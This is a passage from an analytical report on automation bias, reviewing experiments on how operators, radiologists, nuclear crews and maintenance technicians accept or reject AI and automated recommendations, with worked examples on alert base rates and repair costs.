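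The evidence that participants looked at the readings without taking them in is good but indirect. Participants answered the recall questions after deciding, so some may have registered the low flow and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis they had accepted. Of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the essential readings, but those who rejected it had noticed a contradiction, which is easier to remember than a routine value. The unchanged reading times in the first experiment are a separate sign of inattention that doesn't depend on memory.

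Operators who skip a check need an easier one, such as seeing the second thermometer's reading beside the recommendation instead of two screens away. Rejecting a recommendation should also take no more work than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people doing an annotation task were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Explanations can help if they direct people to the evidence. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports a study of chest X-rays in which explanations that participants could check against the image made them look back and forth between the two more often when the AI was wrong. Participants were also less likely to accept its advice without checking it.

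Easier access to a reading does little for an operator who has already opened it and failed to absorb it. This operator needs a task that requires the value, such as typing in the second thermometer's reading or predicting it before the recommendation appears. Software could then point out any mismatch. Manzey and colleagues did not test such a step. They suggest giving operators practical experience of the aid's failures, which reduced commission errors in their own experiment.

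An operator who discounts a contrary reading has already checked the recommendation, but needs a better basis for weighing the result. It would help to know whether the optimizer used the second thermometer and how uncertain its recommendation is under present conditions. An uncertainty flag could show the latter. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, propose adding deliberate friction to the decision, through prompts that make operators reflect on their judgement and through "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a recommendation. Their argument is philosophical, and results on the simpler approach of making an aid more transparent are discouraging. In a ship-avoidance task described in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed 56.6% of an aid's wrong recommendations and 75.3% of its right ones, and greater transparency did not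 significantly reduce their compliance with the wrong ones.

General warnings and instructions seem to be a weak remedy for any of the three. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014) varied how strongly their instructions stressed engagement and accountability, and found few differences when the aid first failed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* used a simple classification task with a simulated AI. It reports that when the AI was wrong, people who had been warned made errors in 32% of cases on average and people who hadn't been warned in 35%, while people working unaided got 4% of the same cases wrong. Manzey's students had also received an explicit warning.

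### Wrong advice and missing advice

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared the effects of wrong advice and missing advice in an environmental process-control simulation. After several trials with perfect advice, one group received a wrong recommendation and another lost the aid. A control group never had an aid. Correct advice had made diagnosis faster and more accurate and had reduced workload. Both failures reversed these gains, but wrong advice reduced accuracy far more than missing advice did. People who lost the aid mainly took longer, with a modest loss of accuracy.

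In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues report a similar experiment in which 49 people ran the life-support simulation Manzey had used. Participants' repair orders were right 89% of the time with correct advice, 66% with no advice and 17% with wrong advice. They always went without advice after receiving the wrong advice, so they had already learned that the aid could fail, which may have exaggerated the difference between those two conditions. They had also trained for well under an hour, which may help explain why they did so much worse than Manzey's students.

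Half of these participants worked at 5 a.m. and half at 5 p.m. When the aid was wrong, the early group took more diagnostic steps than when it was right, but the afternoon group did not. The extra steps did not make the early group significantly more accurate. This fits Manzey's finding that people can gather the right evidence and still miss what it means, although these participants had so little training that some may not have known how to interpret the evidence.

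Missing advice did limited harm in the life-support simulation because an alarm still alerted people to the problem, so they knew they had to decide for themselves. Missing advice is more dangerous when people take it to mean that nothing is wrong. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a cockpit-style experiment with student volunteers. About 65% made errors when the computer prompted them to do something wrong, even though the flight instruments contradicted the prompt. When the computer failed to alert them to something that needed action, the error rate was 41%, compared with 3% among people who had no computer to rely on.

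Wickens and colleagues conclude that an aid should indicate when its confidence is low. The cockpit results suggest that a setpoint optimizer should also display a notice when it withholds a doubtful recommendation, because an operator who sees no new recommendation may reasonably conclude that the present setpoint is fine.

### Evidence from learned systems

The closest recent tests with AI trained on data come from medicine. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced readers from the British breast-screening programme examined 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same images six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The readers' median detection rate for these cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

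On 14 other images, the AI marked something suspicious although the patient had no cancer. With AI, readers correctly cleared a median of 39% of these images, up from 21% without it. A missing mark was therefore more harmful than a false one. This is compatible with the process-control result because an unmarked mammogram looks like a judgement that nothing is wrong, much like the computer's silence in the cockpit experiment.

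Eye-tracking showed that readers searched slightly less on the cancers the AI had missed, at 0.44 fixations a second compared with 0.47. This difference is small compared with the large drop in detection, so reduced searching may not fully explain it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, notes that the readers had little prior exposure to AI support and that the study covered only one vendor's system. The proportion of AI errors was also far higher than is normal in a screening clinic.

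The loss can be much smaller when people form their own judgement first. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compares radiography participants' initial answers with those they gave after seeing the AI's decision and a heatmap of the areas it was based on. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the mammogram study, but the result gives some support to asking plant operators what they would do before showing them the optimizer's answer, at least for the few recommendations where an error would be serious.

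Industrial research lags behind these medical studies. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a conversational assistant based on a language model with a graphical display in industrial tasks, but it measures how much people intended to rely on the support, not whether they accepted wrong advice.

Manzey's aid made isolated errors that the readings plainly contradicted. A learned optimizer's errors may come in clusters, for instance after a change of catalyst, and the contrary evidence may be a temperature drift of a degree or two instead of an obviously low flow. Clustering could help operators, since people who had seen one wrong diagnosis were much better at catching the next. But operators would first have to find out that the earlier recommendation was wrong, and if the evidence is weak or delayed, they may accept several wrong recommendations before they do.

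## What simulator studies of chemical and nuclear control rooms found

Control-room simulators come closer to real plant work than the life-support task that Manzey's students ran. Participants watch several screens, face dozens of possible alarms and control a process that keeps changing. One experiment in a simulated chemical plant tested an AI assistant that worked out its own advice instead of following a script. Studies in simulated nuclear plants tested automation with licensed operators. The chemical experiment and the main nuclear one can show how automation affects speed, attention and the handling of equipment faults. They can't show how often operators would follow a bad recommendation, because neither included deliberately wrong advice.

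### An AI assistant in a formaldehyde plant

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, report an experiment with 48 volunteers, most of them master's students in chemical engineering. They ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Twenty-three had on-screen procedures and alarms coloured by priority. The other 25 had the same tools plus an AI assistant. Each person dealt with three faults, always in this order:

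1. **Pressure fault:** The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails. Nitrogen normally fills the space left by the methanol that the pump draws out, so the pressure drops when the nitrogen flow does. The operator has to switch the nitrogen valve to manual and set the flow.
2. **Nitrogen fault:** The tank's main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup, which takes two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime.
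3. **Temperature fault:** A temperature controller downstream of the reactor fails, and adjusting the cooling water by hand does not help. The operator has to call a supervisor, who sends someone to the equipment, and keep the reactor from overheating while many other alarms come in.

The assistant uses a probabilistic model of the plant, built mainly from physical equations. It detects faults by looking for readings that do not belong together:

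conflict = log [ P(reading 1) × P(reading 2) × … ÷ P(all the readings together) ]

A positive result means the readings coincide less often than they would if unrelated. Suppose automatic control is on 95% of the time and nitrogen flow is low 5% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 4.75% of the time. But automatic control normally keeps the flow up, so the combination might have a probability of only 0.1% in the model, which makes the conflict positive. The assistant then searches for a fault that would explain the readings, such as a failed valve controller.

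The assistant forecasts the tank pressure for each of the next ten minutes. For each possible action, it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability given the readings, then adds up the results. It recommends the action with the highest total. A tank explosion, for example, counts as a loss of about $1 million. In the pressure fault, the assistant recommends switching the valve to manual and setting a flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A separate reinforcement-learning program suggests an exact figure of 5.6, which the assistant shows only because it falls within that range.

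### Faster reactions, similar outcomes

The table shows average times for the 21 people in each group whose performance data the researchers analysed. "First action" is the first control step the procedure calls for, such as switching the nitrogen valve to manual. "Correct setting" is when the participant had adjusted the control properly.

| Fault | First action, no AI | First action, with AI | Correct setting, no AI | Correct setting, with AI |
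|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 276 s | 107 s | 339 s | 259 s |
| Nitrogen | 267 s | 63 s | 361 s | 155 s |
| Temperature | 190 s | 117 s | 788 s | 680 s |

People with the assistant took their first action significantly sooner in the pressure and nitrogen faults, and reached the correct setting significantly sooner in the nitrogen fault. The other differences could have been due to chance, including both differences in the temperature fault, which was the hardest.

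In the pressure fault, the AI group acted 169 seconds sooner on average but reached the correct setting only 80 seconds sooner, so the assistant evidently helped people start more than it helped them find the right value. Its effect also varied widely between people. The standard deviation of the AI group's first-action time in this fault was 131 seconds, larger than the average.

Part of the gain probably came from earlier warning. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support in Control* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the assistant could identify the cause of a predicted failure before any alarm went off. People without it had to spot the trend themselves or wait for the alarm. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of the assistant's advice from the benefit of its earlier warning, some of which a well-placed early alarm might have provided.

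Abbas and colleagues, who also trained a model to predict participants' failures from the plant's logs, compared whether each run ended in a safe state, air contaminating the tank, a plant shutdown or an overheated reactor. Despite the time saved, the consequences averaged over the faults were nearly the same for the two groups. The AI group followed the operating guidelines more accurately overall, but its accuracy fell and its workload rose when there were many alarms. By then participants were struggling to carry out the advice precisely, so better advice alone might not have helped them.

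### Situation awareness

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured situation awareness in two ways. During each fault, a researcher asked the participant three questions without pausing the simulation and scored the answers from 1 to 5. After each fault, participants rated the situation and their own grasp of it in a ten-item questionnaire. The AI group scored significantly lower on the live questions, but questionnaire scores did not differ significantly between the groups. Live questions are better evidence in principle, because people who have lost track of a process may not know it.

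But the two groups got different live questions, and Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) give the wording in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*. People without the AI had to say which of two alarms they should check first, and later why an alarm had come on and what they intended to do. People with the AI had to say what the assistant's message was about, and whether it was clear what to do and why. The two sets of questions tested different knowledge, and because the researchers had to choose the right version, they knew which group they were scoring.

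The third question was the same for everyone. After the participant acted, the researcher asked what would now change in the system, and why. The AI group scored significantly lower here too, which makes the loss of awareness more credible. Predicting what will change is also the kind of awareness that matters most for monitoring a setpoint change.

The timing of the questions may explain some of the difference. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that the researchers usually asked their first question around the sixth minute, but asked people with the AI as early as the second minute because its advice arrived sooner. This gave those people less time to learn what was happening before they were questioned.

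Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that working through a procedure, though slower, gives people a better understanding of the situation. This is plausible because the assistant saved time partly by removing the steps that make an operator look at the plant. The procedure for low tank pressure has two troubleshooting steps, two control steps and two steps for evaluating the result, but the assistant listed only the necessary actions. An optimizer could keep some of the removed steps by prompting the operator to confirm a reading before a setpoint change and to check a trend after it.

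Abbas and colleagues write in their abstract and conclusion that awareness increased with the AI, but in their comparison of the two groups and their discussion, they report that it was lower. The abstract is misleading because the group comparison is the relevant evidence of the assistant's effect.

The more favourable account may reflect a pattern within the AI group, where people who followed the assistant more closely tended to score higher on the live questions. This does not show that following it improved their awareness, because two of the three questions were about the assistant's advice and people who had read it carefully were bound to do better on them.

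The evidence on workload is also weaker than the papers' summaries imply. Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the AI assistant noticeably reduced workload, but the overall workload score did not differ significantly between the groups. Of the score's six components, only frustration was significantly lower with the AI. The AI group also had a lower heart rate, but the difference was only borderline significant. The heart rate data came from 31 people, and the researchers had not adjusted it for individual differences.

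### How participants used the advice

The assistant's first advice was not always right. In the nitrogen fault, it first blamed the valve's controller, then changed its diagnosis ten seconds later because the flow was still low. In the temperature fault, it first recommended adjusting the cooling water by hand. When that failed, it told the participant to call the supervisor. The assistant corrected itself both times, so the participant did not have to catch the mistake. The researchers did not use seeded errors (deliberately wrong recommendations) to test whether operators would notice them, so the experiment measured speed and attention but not commission errors.

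Abbas and colleagues treated the assistant's recommended values as "ideally optimal" and counted any departure from them as human error. By that measure, an operator who rightly rejected a bad value would be marked as making an error.

Checking good advice also takes time without improving the result. In one pair of participants that Abbas and colleagues compared, the person who checked the AI against the written procedures recovered more slowly, and with worse consequences, than the one who relied on the AI. Checking could prevent an accident when an assistant is sometimes badly wrong, so an experiment has to include some wrong advice to measure the benefit of checking.

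Amazu and colleagues report that many participants preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI assistant, and some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to read a procedure through. Others tried to follow both at once, thought the two conflicted and stopped using the AI. Several did not notice its suggestions at first. Participants also often forgot to press the button that acknowledged a suggestion, so a record of button presses would not have reliably shown which advice they were following.

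The same researchers recommend hiding the AI's suggestions until operators have formed their own judgement and ask to see them. The radiography study supports this order, but waiting would reduce the head start that made the AI group faster. A minute's delay does almost no harm for a routine setpoint change. When tank pressure is falling, it may be better to show the warning immediately and hold back only the recommended action.

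Ordinary interface design also mattered. The formaldehyde experiment was part of a larger study of 92 people, some of whom worked without alarm priorities. Those without priorities often picked the wrong alarm and found the right one by trial and error, and they took longer to react than the other groups. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

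### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Many human-factors researchers expect that as the degree of automation rises, operators will perform better while the automation works but worse when it fails, because they have lost touch with the process. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this view in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

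The main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of them published with another colleague in 2014. Every experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked these from least to most automated and calculated how consistently each result rose or fell with the ranking. A correlation of +1 means that the result rose with every step up in automation, −1 means that it fell with every step, and 0 means that there was no consistent direction. The averages were:

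| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload as rated by participants | −0.24 |

The results for performance and awareness were statistically significant, although the awareness result only barely was (*p* = 0.049). The result for workload was not significant.

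Automation seemed most likely to do harm when it went from analysing information to choosing an action. For the acetone reactor, software that shows the likely effects of 336, 338 and 340 K only analyses information, while an optimizer that recommends 338 K chooses an action, even if an operator still has to press the button.

The meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces, a limit it acknowledges. It also measured failure mainly by how well people took over by hand when the automation stopped working altogether, which is a different problem from automation that keeps running and gives bad advice. A higher degree of automation may not make both problems worse. In Manzey's first experiment, which the meta-analysis includes, people with the most automated aid became slightly worse at manual control but were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis.

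### The test with licensed nuclear crews

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the trade-off in licensed professional crews. The crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear plant's control room and the behaviour of the whole plant. A computerized system helped them test the pressure relief system, with either no automation or one of three degrees of it. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts. They did not find the expected effects on workload or on how crews handled failures.

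Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment did not properly test the model. Their best objection is that the simulated failure was a relief-system valve that did not close, while the computerized procedure system kept working. A test of the lumberjack effect would have required the procedure system itself to stop or make a mistake, such as recommending a wrong step. An aid that works throughout a plant fault might well help people deal with the fault.

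This objection limits what the experiment can show, but the result is still useful because equipment faults that occur while the automation is working are a normal part of running a plant. Jamieson and Skraaning found no sign that more automation made professionals worse at handling them. The formaldehyde experiment also combined faulty equipment with a working aid, so it does not settle the dispute either.

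Wickens and colleagues also question the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew how important various plant measurements were at a given moment, but not whether they knew the current values. An operator might know that a relief valve's position is critical without knowing that it is open. The objection is reasonable, since operators could answer many of the questions correctly from general knowledge of the plant. But it does not explain why awareness rose when the same crews used more automation, which should not have increased their general knowledge. More automation may have given them time to think about which measurements mattered, even if they knew no more about the values.

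The crews' ratings of how out of touch they felt with the process followed the pattern the lumberjack model predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance did not show the same effect, but Wickens and colleagues think they deserved more. The ratings are a reason to look for the problem with a better test, though operators can feel out of touch and still perform well, or feel in control and perform badly.

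The experiment also had only eight crews in each condition, which Wickens and colleagues point out may have been too few to detect a difference in how crews handled failures. As a rough guide, a simple comparison of two conditions with the same eight crews has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences across crews, which is a very large effect. A smaller but still dangerous loss of performance could easily have gone undetected. The small sample does not explain the awareness result in the same way, because there the researchers found a change in the opposite direction.

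The last objection is that Jamieson and Skraaning did not measure routine performance, so they could not test whether more automation brings the benefits that are supposed to come with worse failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning had already criticised the use of automation levels as a guide to design in a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, and in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, where they doubted that existing data could support design decisions for complex work. Wickens and colleagues were defending their own meta-analysis, and they note that the nuclear experiment was not originally planned as a test of their model.

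Jamieson and Skraaning have the better evidence on participants, because licensed crews doing realistic work are much closer to the people who supervise plants. The meta-analysis has the better evidence on failure type, because the automation itself broke down in its experiments. It also has more statistical power because it pools 18 experiments, although its awareness result is fragile. Together, the evidence supports planning for operators to perform worse when they suddenly lose highly automated support, but the size of that effect among professionals is unknown. The evidence offers no good reason to expect that a lower degree of automation would by itself stop operators from accepting wrong setpoints.

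### Showing operators what automation is doing

If automation causes operators to lose track of a process, a natural remedy is to show them what the automation is doing. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) tested this in three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope nuclear simulators.

In the first two experiments, crews could see what local automation was doing, including the controllers, interlocks and automatic programs that run or protect individual components. If a pump would not start, for example, an operator could see that an interlock was blocking it. Crews performed better with this information. In the third experiment, automation carried out whole procedures, and separate displays showed what it was doing. The researchers did not find the same benefit there.

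One possible reason is that local automation is easier to explain. An interlock follows a simple rule, and the operator can see from its state why the pump is not running. Automation that carries out a procedure takes a series of steps, and an operator who sees the current step still has to judge whether it is the right one. The separate displays may also have contributed, since crews had to divide their attention between the automation and the process. The experiments changed both the type of automation and how it was presented, so they cannot show which mattered.

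A setpoint optimizer is more like procedure automation than an interlock. A display that reads "raising reactor temperature to 338 K" would show the operator what the optimizer is doing but give no reason to doubt it. Greater transparency did not solve this problem in the ship-avoidance study either. Transparency seems more likely to help when it shows the operator a simple, usable fact, such as that the optimizer has reached its upper temperature limit or stopped receiving data from a sensor.

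### Students and professionals

Students are easier to recruit than licensed operators, so researchers can study enough of them to detect moderate effects. But most of the students in the formaldehyde experiment had never run a plant. The students watched a five-minute video, trained for 30 to 45 minutes and then worked alone. On average, they rated their familiarity with control rooms at 2 out of 5. The nuclear operators were licensed and worked in crews, so a colleague could notice what one person missed.

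Experience could make operators either more or less likely to defer. An experienced operator knows how the process usually behaves and has a better chance of recognising a bad setpoint. But years of good results can also lead an operator to stop looking for bad setpoints, as may have happened at Yokkaichi, and the mammogram study suggests that professional skill does not fully protect against deference.

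The formaldehyde data don't establish whether more experienced people rely on the AI more or less. Abbas and colleagues observed that people who knew the industry better tended to prefer written procedures, while the least experienced favoured the AI. But this came from a selected group of six people, of whom only one rated their familiarity with the industry above 3 and only one below. Across the experiment, people who were more familiar with control rooms tended to use the AI's suggestions more.

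Awareness fell among students using an AI assistant and rose among licensed crews using automated procedures. This difference between the chemical and nuclear results cannot be attributed to experience, because the experiments also used different plants, kinds of automation and measures of awareness, any of which could have reversed the result.

Researchers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran three large experiments in which novices performed common control-room tasks. They then ran a fourth with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator to check whether the earlier findings held. Researchers could study deference in the same way, using students to compare many ways of presenting a wrong setpoint and then testing the most promising few on working operators. Much of the equipment already exists because US nuclear plants must have simulators for licensing tests and operator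 retraining, according to *Novices as models of expert operators*.

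## Deference to predictive maintenance alerts

Plants also use AI to decide when to repair equipment. A predictive maintenance system looks for early signs of wear in data such as vibration, temperature and pressure, and alerts staff when a machine seems likely to fail. Staff can defer to it by replacing a part just because an alert appeared, or skipping an inspection just because none did. Skipped inspections are harder to spot afterwards, since there is no alert in the log to review.

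### From sensor readings to an alert

Suppose the pump that feeds the acetone reactor has several sensors. Software first condenses their readings into statistics called features. *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe G., 2021) describes a system for hydraulic equipment that began with 68 features from 17 sensors. The features included each signal's average, variance and kurtosis, which is high when a signal has occasional sharp spikes. A machine-learning model then used these features to classify a valve, pump or cooler as normal, slightly faulty or failed.

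For an experiment, the researchers simplified this to five features per component. The system compares each feature with thresholds to get a probability for each state, then takes a weighted average. If the feed pump's five features gave failure probabilities of 80%, 60%, 50%, 20% and 10%, with weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the result would be

0.3 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.1 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%

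This model estimates a component's present condition. A model that forecasts failure can use the same kinds of features, but it learns from records of whether each machine failed within a later period, such as the next 30 days.

A remaining-life estimate gives a time instead of a probability. If a pump's vibration is 4 mm/s, rises by 0.1 mm/s a day and must stay below 7 mm/s, the pump has about 30 days left. Wear often speeds up near the end of a pump's life, so a straight-line estimate like this can be too long.

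The system issues an alert when the probability of failure rises above a threshold or the remaining life falls below one. Alerts often carry a severity label, which may not mean what staff assume. In *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, Harris and Yellen (2024) studied a fleet of about 700 heavy trucks whose technicians received breakdown alerts from a commercial AI tool. The fleet's managers, not the AI, had assigned the labels by type of fault, so every cylinder-head alert was "high" and every coolant-leak alert "medium". High alerts predicted breakdowns much better than medium ones, so a technician who read "high" as a high probability of breakdown would have been roughly right.

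### Slow feedback and missing evidence

A decision about a predictive maintenance alert can usually wait days, which is enough time to take a second vibration reading or look inside the pump. Time pressure is therefore a weaker excuse for deferring to these alerts than for deferring to a control-room system that recommends a new setpoint every five minutes.

The slower pace also makes it harder to learn whether the alerts are reliable. If the technician replaces the pump, nobody will find out whether the old one would have failed. The new pump runs normally either way, so every replacement seems to have worked. Harris and Yellen ran into this problem when they compared technicians' judgements of risk with actual breakdowns, because they had to leave out every week in which a truck was in for repair. The remaining weeks probably contained more of the trucks that technicians had considered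 safe.

Examining the old part can supply some of the missing evidence. A badly worn bearing shows that the alert had a basis, although it doesn't show whether the bearing would have lasted another month. A workshop that scraps parts without examining them loses this evidence. Gaps in the evidence can also distort the model's training. A model retrained on maintenance records that count every repaired machine as one that did not fail may treat real warning signs as harmless. Counting every repair as a failure prevented gives the model credit for needless work.

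### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even an accurate system can give mostly false alerts when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 machines will fail soon, and the system flags 90% of those 10 and 5% of the other 990.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will fail soon | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Will not fail soon | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |
| Total | about 59 | about 941 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 59 alerts, about 15%, are right. People who expect 90% of alerts to be right because the system catches 90% of failures commit the base-rate fallacy by ignoring how rare failures are. Computer security has the same problem in a more extreme form. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large security operation, where only about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack.

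Staff who defer to the alerts replace parts on all 59 machines, 50 of them needlessly. This may still be cheaper than ignoring the alerts. If a repair costs $600 and a breakdown $5,000, repairing all 59 machines costs about $35,000 and prevents $45,000 of breakdowns. But if a $100 inspection could reliably identify the nine failing machines, inspecting all 59 and repairing only those nine would cost about $11,000, which is about $24,000 less than deferring to the alerts.

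In general, a repair is worthwhile when

probability of breakdown > cost of repair ÷ cost of breakdown

With these costs, the threshold is 12%, so an alert with a 15% chance of being right justifies a repair if no cheaper check is available. If the spare part cost three times as much, the same alert would not justify the repair. In *Toward Decision-Oriented Prognostics*, Xie, Abdin and Fang (2025) ask whether more accurate predictions necessarily lead to better maintenance decisions, and propose a method that incorporates these economic trade-offs.

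Staff who defer to the absence of an alert treat all 941 unflagged machines as healthy, and they are right about 940 of them. An unflagged machine has roughly a 0.1% risk of failing, down from 1% before the system gave its results, so it makes sense to inspect these machines less often. But if the plant stops inspecting them altogether, it loses its best chance of finding the tenth failing machine before it breaks down. The risk is also higher where a sensor has stopped working or the training data didn't include that kind of fault, and such a machine can look the same as a healthy one on the maintenance screen. Similar trouble occurred in the cockpit and mammogram experiments when an aid failed to flag something.

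### How false alerts teach staff to ignore true ones

In this example, a technician who inspects ten flagged machines has almost a one in five chance of finding nothing wrong with any of them. A technician who ignores an alert will see the machine keep running about 85% of the time, so ignoring it will seem to have been right. Replacing every flagged part would seem just as successful. Either habit can therefore last a long time without anyone discovering the mistake.

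The best-documented examples of staff ignoring frequent alerts come from medicine. *Veritas-RPM* (2026), a paper on remote patient monitoring, cites studies in which high alarm volumes led staff to override more alarms, respond later and trust the monitoring less. According to *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts from various drug-safety systems, and may have overridden important ones. Override rates don't measure how many alerts should have been overridden, and acceptance rates for setpoints have the same limitation.

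A stricter threshold reduces false alerts but misses more failures, so the absence of an alert is weaker evidence that a machine is healthy. Suppose a new threshold flags only 1% of the healthy machines but catches six of the ten that will fail. It would produce 16 alerts instead of 59, and 38% of them would be correct instead of 15%. Technicians would probably take each alert more seriously, but the system would miss four failing machines instead of one. A plant that makes this change should inspect its unflagged machines more often than before.

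Finding the causes of false alerts can help without this trade-off. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) tested a language-model agent on industrial monitoring data and found that faulty sensors and cables caused most false alarms, as they do in existing systems. The agent's designers could instruct it to wait for clear signs of a fault before raising an alarm, and to be more sensitive to critical faults. The agent scored 75% when it chose to raise an alarm and 67% when the test required a prediction. Since most false alarms came from sensors and cables, technicians could check those before opening the machine.

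### What technicians did with alerts in a trucking fleet

Harris and Yellen studied in detail how technicians used such alerts in the field. Each technician looked after 30 to 60 trucks. A typical truck produced 136 fault codes a month, so a technician with 45 trucks might face about 6,000, most of them false according to the technicians. The AI tool, which the fleet bought in March 2020, used the same codes and sensor readings but produced far fewer alerts. In about 60% of truck-months, it produced none.

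High-severity alerts came before 21.4% of breakdowns and appeared in 2.3% of the weeks without one. Trucks broke down in about 1.7% of weeks, so roughly 14% of these alerts were followed by a breakdown, close to the 15% in the worked example. The share of useful alerts is probably higher, because some repairs must have prevented the predicted breakdowns.

Technicians repaired the truck in the same week after only 36.6% of high-severity alerts, but the alerts still made repairs more likely. Before the fleet had the tool, the chance of a repair rose by 8.3 percentage points from the previous week when a truck had the sort of readings that would later trigger an alert. With the tool, it rose by 26.3 points. The difference of 18 points is the best estimate of the alerts' effect.

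Technicians acted on 36.6% of the alerts, and it is hard to say whether that was too many or too few. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* lists several definitions of excessive reliance, including accepting a system's suggestions more often than the system is right. By that standard the technicians relied on the alerts too much, since only about 14% of alerts came before a breakdown. But Harris and Yellen estimate that a repair was worthwhile, on average, once the risk of a breakdown exceeded about 11.5%, which would justify repairs after many alerts that turned out to be false. The threshold also varied widely, and a missing part or a full workshop could make it sensible to wait even when the risk was high. Technicians probably had good reasons like these for ignoring some alerts, but they may have overlooked others.

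In the raw data, neither repairs nor breakdowns changed significantly after the fleet introduced the tool. But the comparison spans the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the average repair became about 21% more expensive afterwards. Harris and Yellen therefore built a model that uses technicians' repair choices to infer how risky they thought each truck was. They then simulated the tool's effect with costs held constant. In the simulation, the tool saved $240 to $480 per truck a year, or 85% of what perfect knowledge of the risk could have saved.

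Those savings came from fewer repairs, and breakdowns did not become less frequent. The fleet's managers had bought the tool to find high-risk trucks, but Harris and Yellen conclude that it was even more valuable for identifying low-risk trucks, which technicians could leave alone. The technicians' reliance on the absence of alerts was therefore profitable overall, at least in the model.

The absence of a high-severity alert was weak evidence that a truck was safe. Nearly 79% of breakdowns came without one, and on the published figures, its absence lowered the risk of a breakdown in a given week only from about 1.7% to 1.4%. The technicians could also see medium-severity alerts and the trucks' own data, and the model's estimate of their judgement covers all of this information. A technician who looked only for high-severity alerts and found none would have had much less reason to skip a repair.

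### Explanations for maintenance predictions

Many designers expect people to rely on an AI more sensibly if it explains its predictions. ITEA's *explain guidebook human centered explainable ai for process industries* warns that staff may misinterpret, misuse or ignore recommendations that lack a clear explanation. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues used the simplified hydraulic system to test this expectation with 24 chemical engineering students, ten of whom had worked in the process industry.

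Each student judged the condition of a valve, pump or cooler in 48 trials, always with the aid's estimate on the screen. The students had learned to check the estimate by reading five sensor averages from graphs, comparing them with thresholds and averaging the resulting probabilities. The aid gave no explanation in a quarter of the trials, and in the rest it showed the weight it had given to each feature, the if-then rules behind its estimate, or both.

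The aid was wrong in eight trials, two for each type of display. In four it used a feature that the company's rules did not allow, and in the other four it gave too much weight to a measurement known to be noisy. The researchers planted these errors and set the weights themselves, so the aid was partly scripted, although it came from a real machine-learning model. Explanations that listed features and weights should have helped expose the errors.

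The explanations did not significantly change how often students correctly accepted or correctly rejected the aid's estimates, nor did they significantly affect trust, workload or response time. The result for wrong estimates is weak evidence, however, because each student saw only two of them with each display. The odds of a correct rejection were 30% to 43% higher with explanations than without. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it could also be a real benefit that the experiment was too small to confirm. The students had also learned to work out the answer themselves, which a technician with 60 trucks would rarely do, so they had less need of the explanations.

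*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) found a larger benefit outside maintenance. In an experiment with non-experts, people overruled 79.1% of an AI's wrong predictions when the predictions came with explanations and 65.8% when they did not. Explanations also made people more likely to follow correct predictions. It remains unclear which explanations help maintenance staff. The University of Toronto's *Human-AI Interaction* project, which has also studied contrastive explanations (why the system predicted one outcome instead of another), reports no consensus on which explanations, if any, would help users.

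### Rejecting an alert on purpose

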